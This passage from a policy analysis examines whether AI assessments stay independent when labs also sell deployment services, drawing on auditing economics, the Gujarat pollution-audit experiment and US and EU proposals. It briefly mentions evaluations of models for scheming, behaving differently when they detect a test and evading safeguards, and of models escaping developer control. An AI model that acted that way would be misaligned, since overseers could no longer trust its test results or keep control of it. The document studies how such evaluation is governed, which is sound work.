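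Accenture's supporters can also reasonably argue that it sees every day how banks and hospitals use models, while nonprofit evaluators know a lot about models but much less about their use. Nor is Accenture tied to one lab. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had signed a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic. A bad finding about Claude might therefore move clients to another of Accenture's partners and cost Accenture little.

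Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the consultants would reduce the pressure on the evaluators, but it could also delay warnings about problems they find. If Faculty learned that Claude tends to leave allergies out of medical notes, Accenture's consultants at a hospital might not hear of it until the evaluators could publish.

### Testing a model and testing a deployment

Faculty will evaluate Claude, but a clinic group that runs a note-writing system on Claude also needs to know how accurate the whole system is. Suppose the model drafts an accurate note 98% of the time when it has the right patient records, and the clinic's connector fetches the right records 90% of the time. About 88% of notes will then be accurate, but an evaluator inside Anthropic would see only the 98% figure.

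Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most audits miss how interactions between components cause failures, because they test either a model alone or a finished application from the outside. Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the combination as a crisis, and another model responds accordingly. The employer ends up with a formal report about a passing remark. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, so testing the parts one by one could miss the fault. Testing the whole chatbot from outside would show that something was wrong but not which part to fix.

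Neumann and Singh also point out that each company in such a chain usually sees only the parts it manages. This is an argument for combining models and services. A lab whose engineers also build the client's system can see the model, prompts and connectors together, and can trace faults that an outsider would struggle to find. But this creates a problem for the client, because the company best able to find a fault also has a stake in where it turns out to be.

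Evaluations of models still help clients. A clinic can't find out for itself whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards. But nearly all the outside assessment that labs pay for or permit is of models rather than deployments. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 included long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. BBVA could not have learned from these tests whether its credit-risk tool worked well.

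Money and skilled people may therefore go to evaluating models rather than deployments. But people who learn to evaluate models at a lab's expense could later assess deployments for clients.

### How independent the specialists are

Specialist evaluators such as METR sell no deployment services, so they do not have Accenture's conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that they have other conflicts. He mapped the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support many of the Forum's members. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies had funded the companies'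 inspectors.

His evidence concerns structure and appearance. He doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator softened, and he writes that individual intentions are not the point. He also used AI extensively to build the map and invited corrections. Still, appearance matters under METR's own policy, where the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

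Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists what Bak-Coleman sees as gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a job with the lab while judging its model. The standard also cannot deal with evaluators' dependence on future access. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, and a nonprofit that exists to evaluate frontier models has little to do without an invitation. Accenture is less exposed to that threat because it has tens of thousands of projects for other clients.

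The labs have begun to address some of these problems. OpenAI's November protocols for the four organisations that assess it include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Public bodies can also assess deployed AI, though not always independently. In October OpenAI and NASK, a Polish research institute, agreed to test advanced AI systems and look for weaknesses together, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*. This gives NASK access it would not otherwise have, but also makes it a partner of the company it tests. Academics usually get access to deployed systems through the customer instead. University of Michigan researchers used their own hospital's records to find that Epic's sepsis alarm missed most cases, and needed nothing from Epic.

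### Who owns the testing tools

Clients can also test AI systems themselves. Promptfoo, one of the most popular tools for this, runs test cases and simulated attacks against an AI application. OpenAI now owns it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Promptfoo is still open source, so anyone can copy and change its code, and that a new version came out on 25 October. The community edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month.

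Clients still have the tool so far, but OpenAI can influence the results through its ready-made tests and the model it suggests as a judge. Judge models tend to favour output from their own model family. A careful client can read the code and change those settings, but a small clinic group would probably accept them.

Other deals went worse for customers. OpenAI hired the team of Context.ai in April 2025, and Anthropic hired the team of Humanloop that August. Both start-ups sold software for evaluating AI applications, and both closed their products, as TechCrunch reported at the time. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracks how models change during training, and Neptune began to wind down its service to outside customers. Its users were mostly people who train models, so its closure matters less to a bank or a clinic. Customers who relied on Humanloop lost its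 product whatever the motive for the deal, but none of these deals shows that a lab wanted to remove a critic. Labs need people who are good at evaluation, and small companies that employ them are an obvious place to look.

Most of the remaining tools have owners with interests of their own. Nvidia makes garak, Microsoft makes PyRIT and Tencent makes A.I.G, and all three sell AI or the hardware for it. The security company Zscaler owns SPLX, the software company Anaconda owns Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike has announced a deal to buy Dreadnode. These buyers don't train frontier models, so the deals reduce the number of separate makers but don't give a lab control of the tools. Two good free tools come from public institutions. The university ETH Zurich makes AgentDojo, and the UK's AI Security Institute makes Inspect.

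Labs could also buy firms that check software by hand. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source software.

Companies that publish rankings of AI models can depend on labs for money even when no lab owns them. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes a site that ranks AI models by users' votes and whose main paying customers are the labs that make those models. The site pairs models at random and hides their names from voters, which makes favouritism harder, but it still depends on the labs' money.

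### What assessors may publish

Outside evaluators who find a fault may not be free to publish it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and wrote that the talks were changing quickly.

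The labs have reason to worry, because an evaluator with an employee's access could take valuable methods to a rival. But another of Reuters' sources said that what a lab considers secret often overlaps with what evaluators need to know to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

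For example, OpenAI reviewed METR's post about OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before publication (METR, 2025). METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR described this as its one material edit, and readers know of it only because METR disclosed it.

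Google let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, test Gemini without either party seeing the other's secrets. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI used AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the benchmarking group MLCommons. After both sides approved the code that would run the test, Google's model weights and the encrypted questions went into a sealed part of a computer. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini was made public. The method gives outside testers access to a model, but the parties must still negotiate what to publish. It might suit a bank, whose loan files are as sensitive as a lab's weights.

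Ordinary customers can face similar limits. Since the 1980s some database companies, most famously Oracle, have used contracts that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Engineers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests had embarrassed Oracle. Cloud companies have tended to use milder terms. Amazon Web Services has let customers publish tests if they include enough detail for others to repeat them and let Amazon test their own products in return. A client that buys a system from a lab's engineers should check the contract for bans or conditions on publishing tests. It should also check for any rule against showing the system's prompts or test cases to an outsider, because an assessor without them would not know how the system had been instructed or tested.

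### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as tools used to sort job applicants or decide whether a person should get a loan. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must show that it meets rules on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses this itself by reviewing its own quality controls and technical documents, and then signs a declaration.

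Outside checks apply mainly to two groups of AI systems. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one if their providers don't fully follow the official technical standards. AI that forms part of a product needs one if the product already does, as many medical devices do. Notified bodies, which are organisations approved by a national authority, carry out these checks. Article 31 of the Act requires them to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not help to design, market or use high-risk systems, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A firm such as Accenture, which installs AI for clients, would therefore struggle to qualify.

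When a lab's engineers build a system inside a customer's business, who has to check it depends on who counts as the provider under the Act. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissions a tool from OpenAI's engineers and runs it as the bank's own is therefore probably the provider, and has to check the tool itself. If the services arm supplies the tool under the arm's name, the arm is the provider and checks its own work. The contract can largely settle which of them is the provider, but in either case the engineers who built the tool would probably write most of the documents.

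BBVA's tool would count as high-risk if it scored individuals but not if it scored only companies. A bank that uses AI to score individuals must assess the effect on their rights before first use, so its own staff do some of the checking. A clinic's note-writing system probably isn't high-risk unless it counts as a medical device.

The duties for hiring and credit tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the EU's governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for these tools and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

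### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City went further than the EU for hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to make or substantially assist hiring decisions to have an independent audit of it from the past year and to publish a summary. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, cannot work for the employer or the seller, and cannot have a financial interest in either. A lab's services arm therefore could not audit a hiring tool it had built, but the rule less clearly excludes a consultancy that installs the same lab's models for other employers.

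The audit is narrow. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports a ratio of 0.75. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and employers decide for themselves whether theirs are covered. An employer that gives a human the final say can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is right.

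Enforcement has been light too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Employers could decide that they didn't need an independent auditor, so the strict definition of one did little good.

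### A comparison that would test the claim

New York's figures count audits but do not compare suppliers, so they do not show whether customers get fewer independent assessments when one company sells them both the model and the engineers. The other evidence comes from individual cases. Accenture's two roles, Bain's partnerships and the closure of Humanloop all suggest that customers can choose from fewer assessors without ties to a lab. But a customer may need only one, and many customers would never have looked for any.

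A proper test would survey businesses that run AI on the same lab's models, comparing those that bought the deployment from the lab's services arm, those that used an outside builder with no ties to the lab, and those that built it with their own staff. The researcher would ask each business whether, in the first year of use, someone with nothing to gain from the result had assessed the system and could publish the findings or act on them. The researcher would need to ask the businesses directly because most assessments are private and a search of websites would miss them.

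The groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the lab, because businesses hire a services arm when they lack AI staff, and businesses without AI staff assess less anyway. A researcher could compare each group before and after May 2026, when the labs launched their ventures. Suppose the share of businesses with an independent assessment fell from 30% to 25% among the services arm's clients and rose from 40% to 45% among clients of outside builders. The gap between the groups would have grown from 10 points to 20, and that ten-point increase is a better estimate of the effect than the final 20-point gap.

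The shortage of engineers allows a cleaner comparison. If a services arm has more willing clients than it can serve, some have to wait for reasons that have little to do with how carefully they test. Those clients could be the comparison group, provided that the arm doesn't simply serve the largest first.

Results for large and small clients need to be separated, because a lab's services arm may displace an independent check at a bank, but a community clinic has few such checks to displace.

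Such a survey would need more clients than the labs' ventures have. If 30% of comparable businesses get an independent assessment and only 20% of a services arm's clients do, a survey would need about 290 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ode has several dozen clients, and with 40 businesses in each group, a survey could reliably detect only a drop from 30% to about 6% or lower. Microsoft and Amazon, whose deployment units have thousands of staff, may have enough clients much sooner.

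## Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor who owns no shares in a lab and has never worked for one may still judge it leniently in the hope of being hired again. A lab's services arm would create the same incentive if it paid outsiders to check the systems it installs. Several proposals would therefore change who picks the assessor and where the fee comes from.

### What a client is worth to its assessor

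Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, described the problem in 1981 for firms that audit companies' accounts. The quality of an audit depends on how likely the auditor is to find a fault and how likely it is to report a fault it has found. DeAngelo called the likelihood of reporting the auditor's independence, and argued that it falls as the auditor expects to earn more from keeping the client.

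In a simplified version of the argument, an auditor gains by reporting a fault only if

k × W > d × F

Here F is the profit the assessor expects from future work for the client, and d is how much a bad report raises the chance that the client drops the assessor. W is the profit from the assessor's other clients, which it would lose if people found out it had kept quiet about a problem, and k is the chance that they would find out.

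Suppose a services arm hires an assessor for the clinic group's system, and the assessor expects $2 million of profit from the arm's later deployments. If reporting a fault makes the arm 50 percentage points more likely to drop the assessor, reporting costs the assessor $1 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that its silence comes out and it loses its other clients, who are worth $5 million. Keeping quiet therefore costs only $0.5 million on average, so the assessor gains by not reporting the fault. An assessor with $20 million of other business would lose $2 million on average by keeping quiet, so it would report the fault. The smaller assessor would also report it if it expected less than $1 million from the services arm.

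Part of F comes from what an assessor learns on the job. A first assessment of the clinic group's system might cost $300,000 and a repeat only $150,000, because the assessor already knows the records and software. A newcomer would have to learn them, so the existing assessor can charge more than $150,000 for the repeat and still keep the work. Assessors who expect this may bid below cost for the first job. DeAngelo thought low first bids did no harm by themselves, because the auditor has already spent that money whatever it reports. The later profits give it a reason to keep quiet about problems.

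Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, argued that such profits can also protect quality, since an auditor with income from many clients has a lot to lose from a scandal. This argument favours a large firm such as Accenture over a small specialist. But F includes all income that depends on a lab's goodwill, and for Accenture that includes the business of installing Claude as well as the evaluation contract.

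Credit ratings offer a direct test of whether it matters who pays the assessor. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of how likely companies were to repay their bonds. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and rose to match them afterwards. They rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest, for bonds that promised high fees or came from weaker companies.

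Other studies suggest that many of the higher ratings were wrong. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites one by Griffin and Tang, who compared how two teams at a single agency judged bundled debts. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

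### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues' study is the best evidence on what happens when someone changes who chooses and pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily needed a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The High Court had set up this system in 1996 with safeguards that look sensible on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

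These safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly measuring a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. When engineers took new measurements at the same factories, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

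For two years, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

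False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories randomly assigned to them, so the change did not come from picking more honest firms. The factories' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most.

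Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Of auditors' readings for suspended particles, 39% were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect, but they gave good reasons to think the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

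Back-checks are harder to do on AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney within days of each other can expect similar numbers, but two assessors may disagree about what counts as a good medical note. Back-checks would suit tests with settled answers, such as running a credit tool on loan files that the bank's analysts have already judged. They would be less useful for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

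### A common pool for AI

Koivula, of the Future of Life Institute, and Tlaie, of SaferAI, proposed a similar pool for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Both organizations are nonprofits that work on AI risk. Each leading company would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together.

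An assessor that annoyed one lab would then keep its income, so F would be much smaller. The main objection is that the labs would still supply most of the money. They could leave a voluntary fund, or jointly press it to choose more lenient assessors. The sums are also small next to what Anthropic alone expects to spend on its arrangement with Accenture. Such a fund would probably need contributions set by law at a higher percentage.

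### Licensed private verifiers

Under the proposal that lawmakers have taken furthest, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private firms, called independent verification organisations, to check whether labs achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball developed the idea, and a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. A similar California bill, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session.

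Supporters argue that private firms can develop tests faster than a government agency. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes this case, arguing that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. One objection is that labs would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, as factories did in Gujarat.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte developed with Lori Trahan, would require large developers to have an outside audit every year of whether they follow their own safety plans. Neither the auditor nor the lab could have a financial interest in the other, and the lab could not make payment depend on the result. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

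The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Licence applicants would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The verifier would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem.

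The threat of losing its licence helps because, in DeAngelo's terms, it gives a verifier more to lose by staying silent. A ban on payment by result helps much less, because a lab can pay every verifier the same fee and still choose a more lenient one next time. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off the auditors it certified, and they still misreported. The American regulator would have far fewer labs to watch, however, and might notice a bad report sooner.

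Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has weaker rules. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill covers would have 72 hours to report it. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This happened in Gujarat's market, where audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to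 contain.

The draft would still require outside evaluation, and Hashim thought its rules on security and on models that escape their developers' control were better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), though this mainly concerned the part that would override state laws.

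Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but a lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside the companies.

The labs are already choosing auditors under a nonbinding accord with the White House. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as participants. With four weeks to find an auditor, the companies will probably turn to firms they already work with.

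### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer pays when an insured model causes harm, so it has a reason to find out how risky the model is and to charge more for a dangerous one. It would choose the inspectors and lose money if they were too lenient. Germany has combined insurance and inspection before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

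Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to reward independent assessment, but they raise the main difficulty. A boiler explosion damages one site, while a failure in a widely used AI model could affect many customers in many countries at once. An insurer can't spread that risk across its clients, and the losses could exceed its assets. Insurance also depends on someone being liable for the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls liability for severe harms the hardest part of a similar plan to turn into a workable rule.

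Insurance looks more practical for installed systems, whose failures are smaller and more independent of one another. The locked-in clinic group turned down an assessment partly because it did not have to pay for the harm to its patients. If the law made the group liable for that harm, the assessment would be worth more to it than the price. An insurer that covered the patients' claims would also have reason to require one.

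### Government evaluators inside the labs

The SAFE AI Act would not use private assessors. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, under which labs would face civil penalties for violations and the government could stop dangerous models in an emergency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the later draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the labs used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

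No lab could drop a government evaluator for a bad report, so F would nearly disappear. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the Senate for something close to this, with binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run programme could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

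The main objection is capacity. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release, and people with the skills often work for labs or hope to. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. A badly staffed agency could give worse assessments than a private firm with a conflict of interest, especially if it had to approve models quickly.

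### Whether anyone can act on the findings

Some critics think the choice of assessor matters little while labs can ignore the result. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues this in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The adviser knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. The adviser also argues that evaluations do harm because they leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the lab should have to prove that it is safe.

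Several readers replied that AI laws do exist, in the EU and in states such as California and New York, and that evaluators helped get some of them passed. One argued that lawmakers can more easily require evaluation if skilled evaluators are already at work. The replies are convincing on the harm, but they don't refute the essay's main point, since a finding changes a lab's behaviour only if someone can use it.

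The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator needs accurate reports as well as the power to act. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories, so it was willing to use its powers. Yet it did little more than formally review audit reports because it thought they were inaccurate. When the reports improved, the dirtiest factories had reason to expect penalties, and they cut their pollution.

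The US proposals differ a good deal on what it takes to block a dangerous product. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic's draft also sends the decision to a court, but the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The government would need to show an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

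### New models and installed systems

None of these thresholds would cover a clinic system that leaves allergies out of notes. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as Anthropic's draft. The Act's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident, and includes only events such as weapons development or attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. One bad note might seriously injure a patient, and many bad notes across clinics could injure more than 50, but not in a single incident.

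| Proposal | Who would assess | What they would assess | Would it reach a clinic's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | assessors the fund chooses | general-purpose models | no |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | licensed verifiers the lab hires | the lab's control of catastrophic risks | no |
| MONITOR Act | private verifiers | new models before release | no |
| Anthropic's draft | evaluators who register themselves | the lab and its frontier models | no |
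| SAFE AI Act | government staff inside labs | models before use or release | only through its liability rules |
| Compulsory insurance | the insurer's inspectors | insured developers | if the law made installers liable and insured |
| White House accord | auditors the lab hires | model safety | no |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. For example, if an AI agent at a bank wrongly closed a customer's account, the lab might have to pay. That would give the lab a reason to test its installed agents, but the client would still not get an independent assessment.

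State laws could fill some of the gap. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft did not affect state rules that apply after deployment, so a state could still have required outside checks of systems in hospitals or banks. The three main bills now before Congress leave stronger state laws in place.

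Customers could also create a pool without waiting for a law. If 20 regional health systems each paid $50,000 a year, they could fund two $0.5 million assessments a year. They could hire the assessor together, share the findings and choose by lot which deployments to assess, so no supplier would know in advance which of its deployments they would check. For a clinic group that spends $2 million on a build, a year's contribution is 2.5% of the price. The assessor would depend on the buyers for its next contract, as Standard & Poor's depended on investors before 1974. The main difficulty would be keeping members paying, because a health system outside the pool would also benefit from any fault the assessor made public.

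## Separating the services business from the model business

None of the bills before Congress would send an outside assessor to examine the clinic group's note-writing system. Another approach is to change how the company that installs it does business. A government could order this, or a lab could do it voluntarily, as IBM did when it unbundled its prices in 1969. The table lists the remedies from mildest to harshest.

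| Remedy | Advice on what to buy | Testing | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised prices | engineers still recommend their own lab | the client can spend the testing money elsewhere | unchanged |
| Separate subsidiary with equal treatment | less pressure to sell, but the owner still profits | unchanged | outside firms can take over a system more easily |
| Ban on assessing one's own installations | unchanged | conflict removed, if there are outsiders to hire | unchanged |
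| Sale of the services business | conflict mostly removed, unless the lab pays commissions | the new owner still tests its own work | less reason to tie new systems to one lab |

Forcing a lab to sell its services business is the harshest remedy, but it would do less for assessment than banning companies from assessing their own installations. A company that bought the OpenAI Deployment Company would still test systems that it had built and wanted to be paid for. The ban would address that conflict directly and cost the lab much less.

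### Itemised prices and tying law

An itemised bill would list the engineers, the model and the testing separately, and the client could buy any of them alone. How much this helps depends on how much the client saves by leaving something out. IBM cut its machine prices by only 3% when it began to charge separately for its engineers. In the earlier example, the clinic group could buy the model for $500,000 and engineers for $300,000, or both for $650,000. If the group bought the model alone and hired equally good engineers from an outside firm for $280,000, it would pay $780,000. Leaving out the lab's engineers saves the group only $150,000, so the outside firm would have to charge less than that to win the work.

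The European Commission faced this problem in its case on Microsoft Teams, a chat and video meeting program that Microsoft included in its Office subscriptions. The case followed a 2020 complaint from Slack, a rival program. In 2023 Microsoft began selling the subscriptions in Europe without Teams for about €2 a month less, but the Commission initially found that this did not go far enough. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments, most of them lasting seven years, that set a price gap of between €1 and €8 a month, depending on the package. They also require Microsoft to let rival programs work with its own and let customers move their Teams data elsewhere. The case concerned competition rather than whether customers could judge Teams properly, but it shows that a regulator who orders separate prices ends up negotiating the gap between them.

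A US appeals court considered a similar discount in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), a dispute between two hospital groups in Oregon. Under its test, a court subtracts the whole discount from the price of the service that rivals also sell, then checks whether the remainder covers the seller's cost. In the clinic group's case, that would leave $150,000 for the lab's engineers. If they cost the lab $200,000, the discount would fail the test, though the lab would break the law only if it also had, or was close to having, a monopoly.

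US law on tying also depends on market power. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital made its surgery patients use one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as separate products but ruled for the hospital, because 70% of the area's patients went to other hospitals. If a lab sent engineers only to clients who run its model, the tie would be illegal only if the lab had power over the supply of engineers, and the labs' few hundred compete with consultancies that employ tens of thousands. A lab that sold its model only to clients who hired its engineers would need power over the market for models instead. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 32% in mid-2025, close to the hospital's 30% share of patients. OpenAI has announced neither condition, and Ode leaves room for rivals' models, so a tying case against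 either looks weak.

Lock-in could make such a case stronger. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Kodak might have power over the repair of its copiers, despite strong competition in copier sales, because owners couldn't cheaply switch to another make. A clinic group with a $9 million exit cost is in much the same position if the lab later refuses to let an outside firm maintain the system.

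Competition authorities have paid more attention to the labs' cloud partnerships than to their services arms. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that the deals could make it harder for the labs to switch cloud suppliers and could give the cloud companies technical and business information that others lacked. Both concerns also apply to a services arm that works inside a client's business, but the staff studied deals made before either lab's services company existed.

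### Today's services arms under the rules of 1956

The 1956 consent decree let IBM keep its service bureaus as long as it ran them through a separate company under strict rules, which neither lab's services company would have met.

| Rule for IBM's subsidiary | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| IBM may own all of it | OpenAI owns most of it and controls it | Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the money, if press reports are right |
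| No use of IBM's name | has "OpenAI" in its name | full name is "Ode with Anthropic" |
| No shared employees | some OpenAI engineers on loan | Anthropic engineers in its core team |
| No one may take orders for IBM's machines | builds on OpenAI's models | installs Claude where it can |
| Machines on the same terms and delivery dates as rivals | engineers design for models that OpenAI has not released | Anthropic staff work inside the team |
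| Prices that cover costs, and audited accounts | OpenAI guarantees the investors' return | most clients pay a fixed fee |

Ode is already more separate in ownership than IBM's subsidiary was, but much less separate in its daily work. Companies in this business often call themselves "standalone", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026) describes Anthropic's planned European venture as an independent company. These terms usually refer to a company's legal form, so readers can learn little from them about whose engineers do the work or whose models they install.

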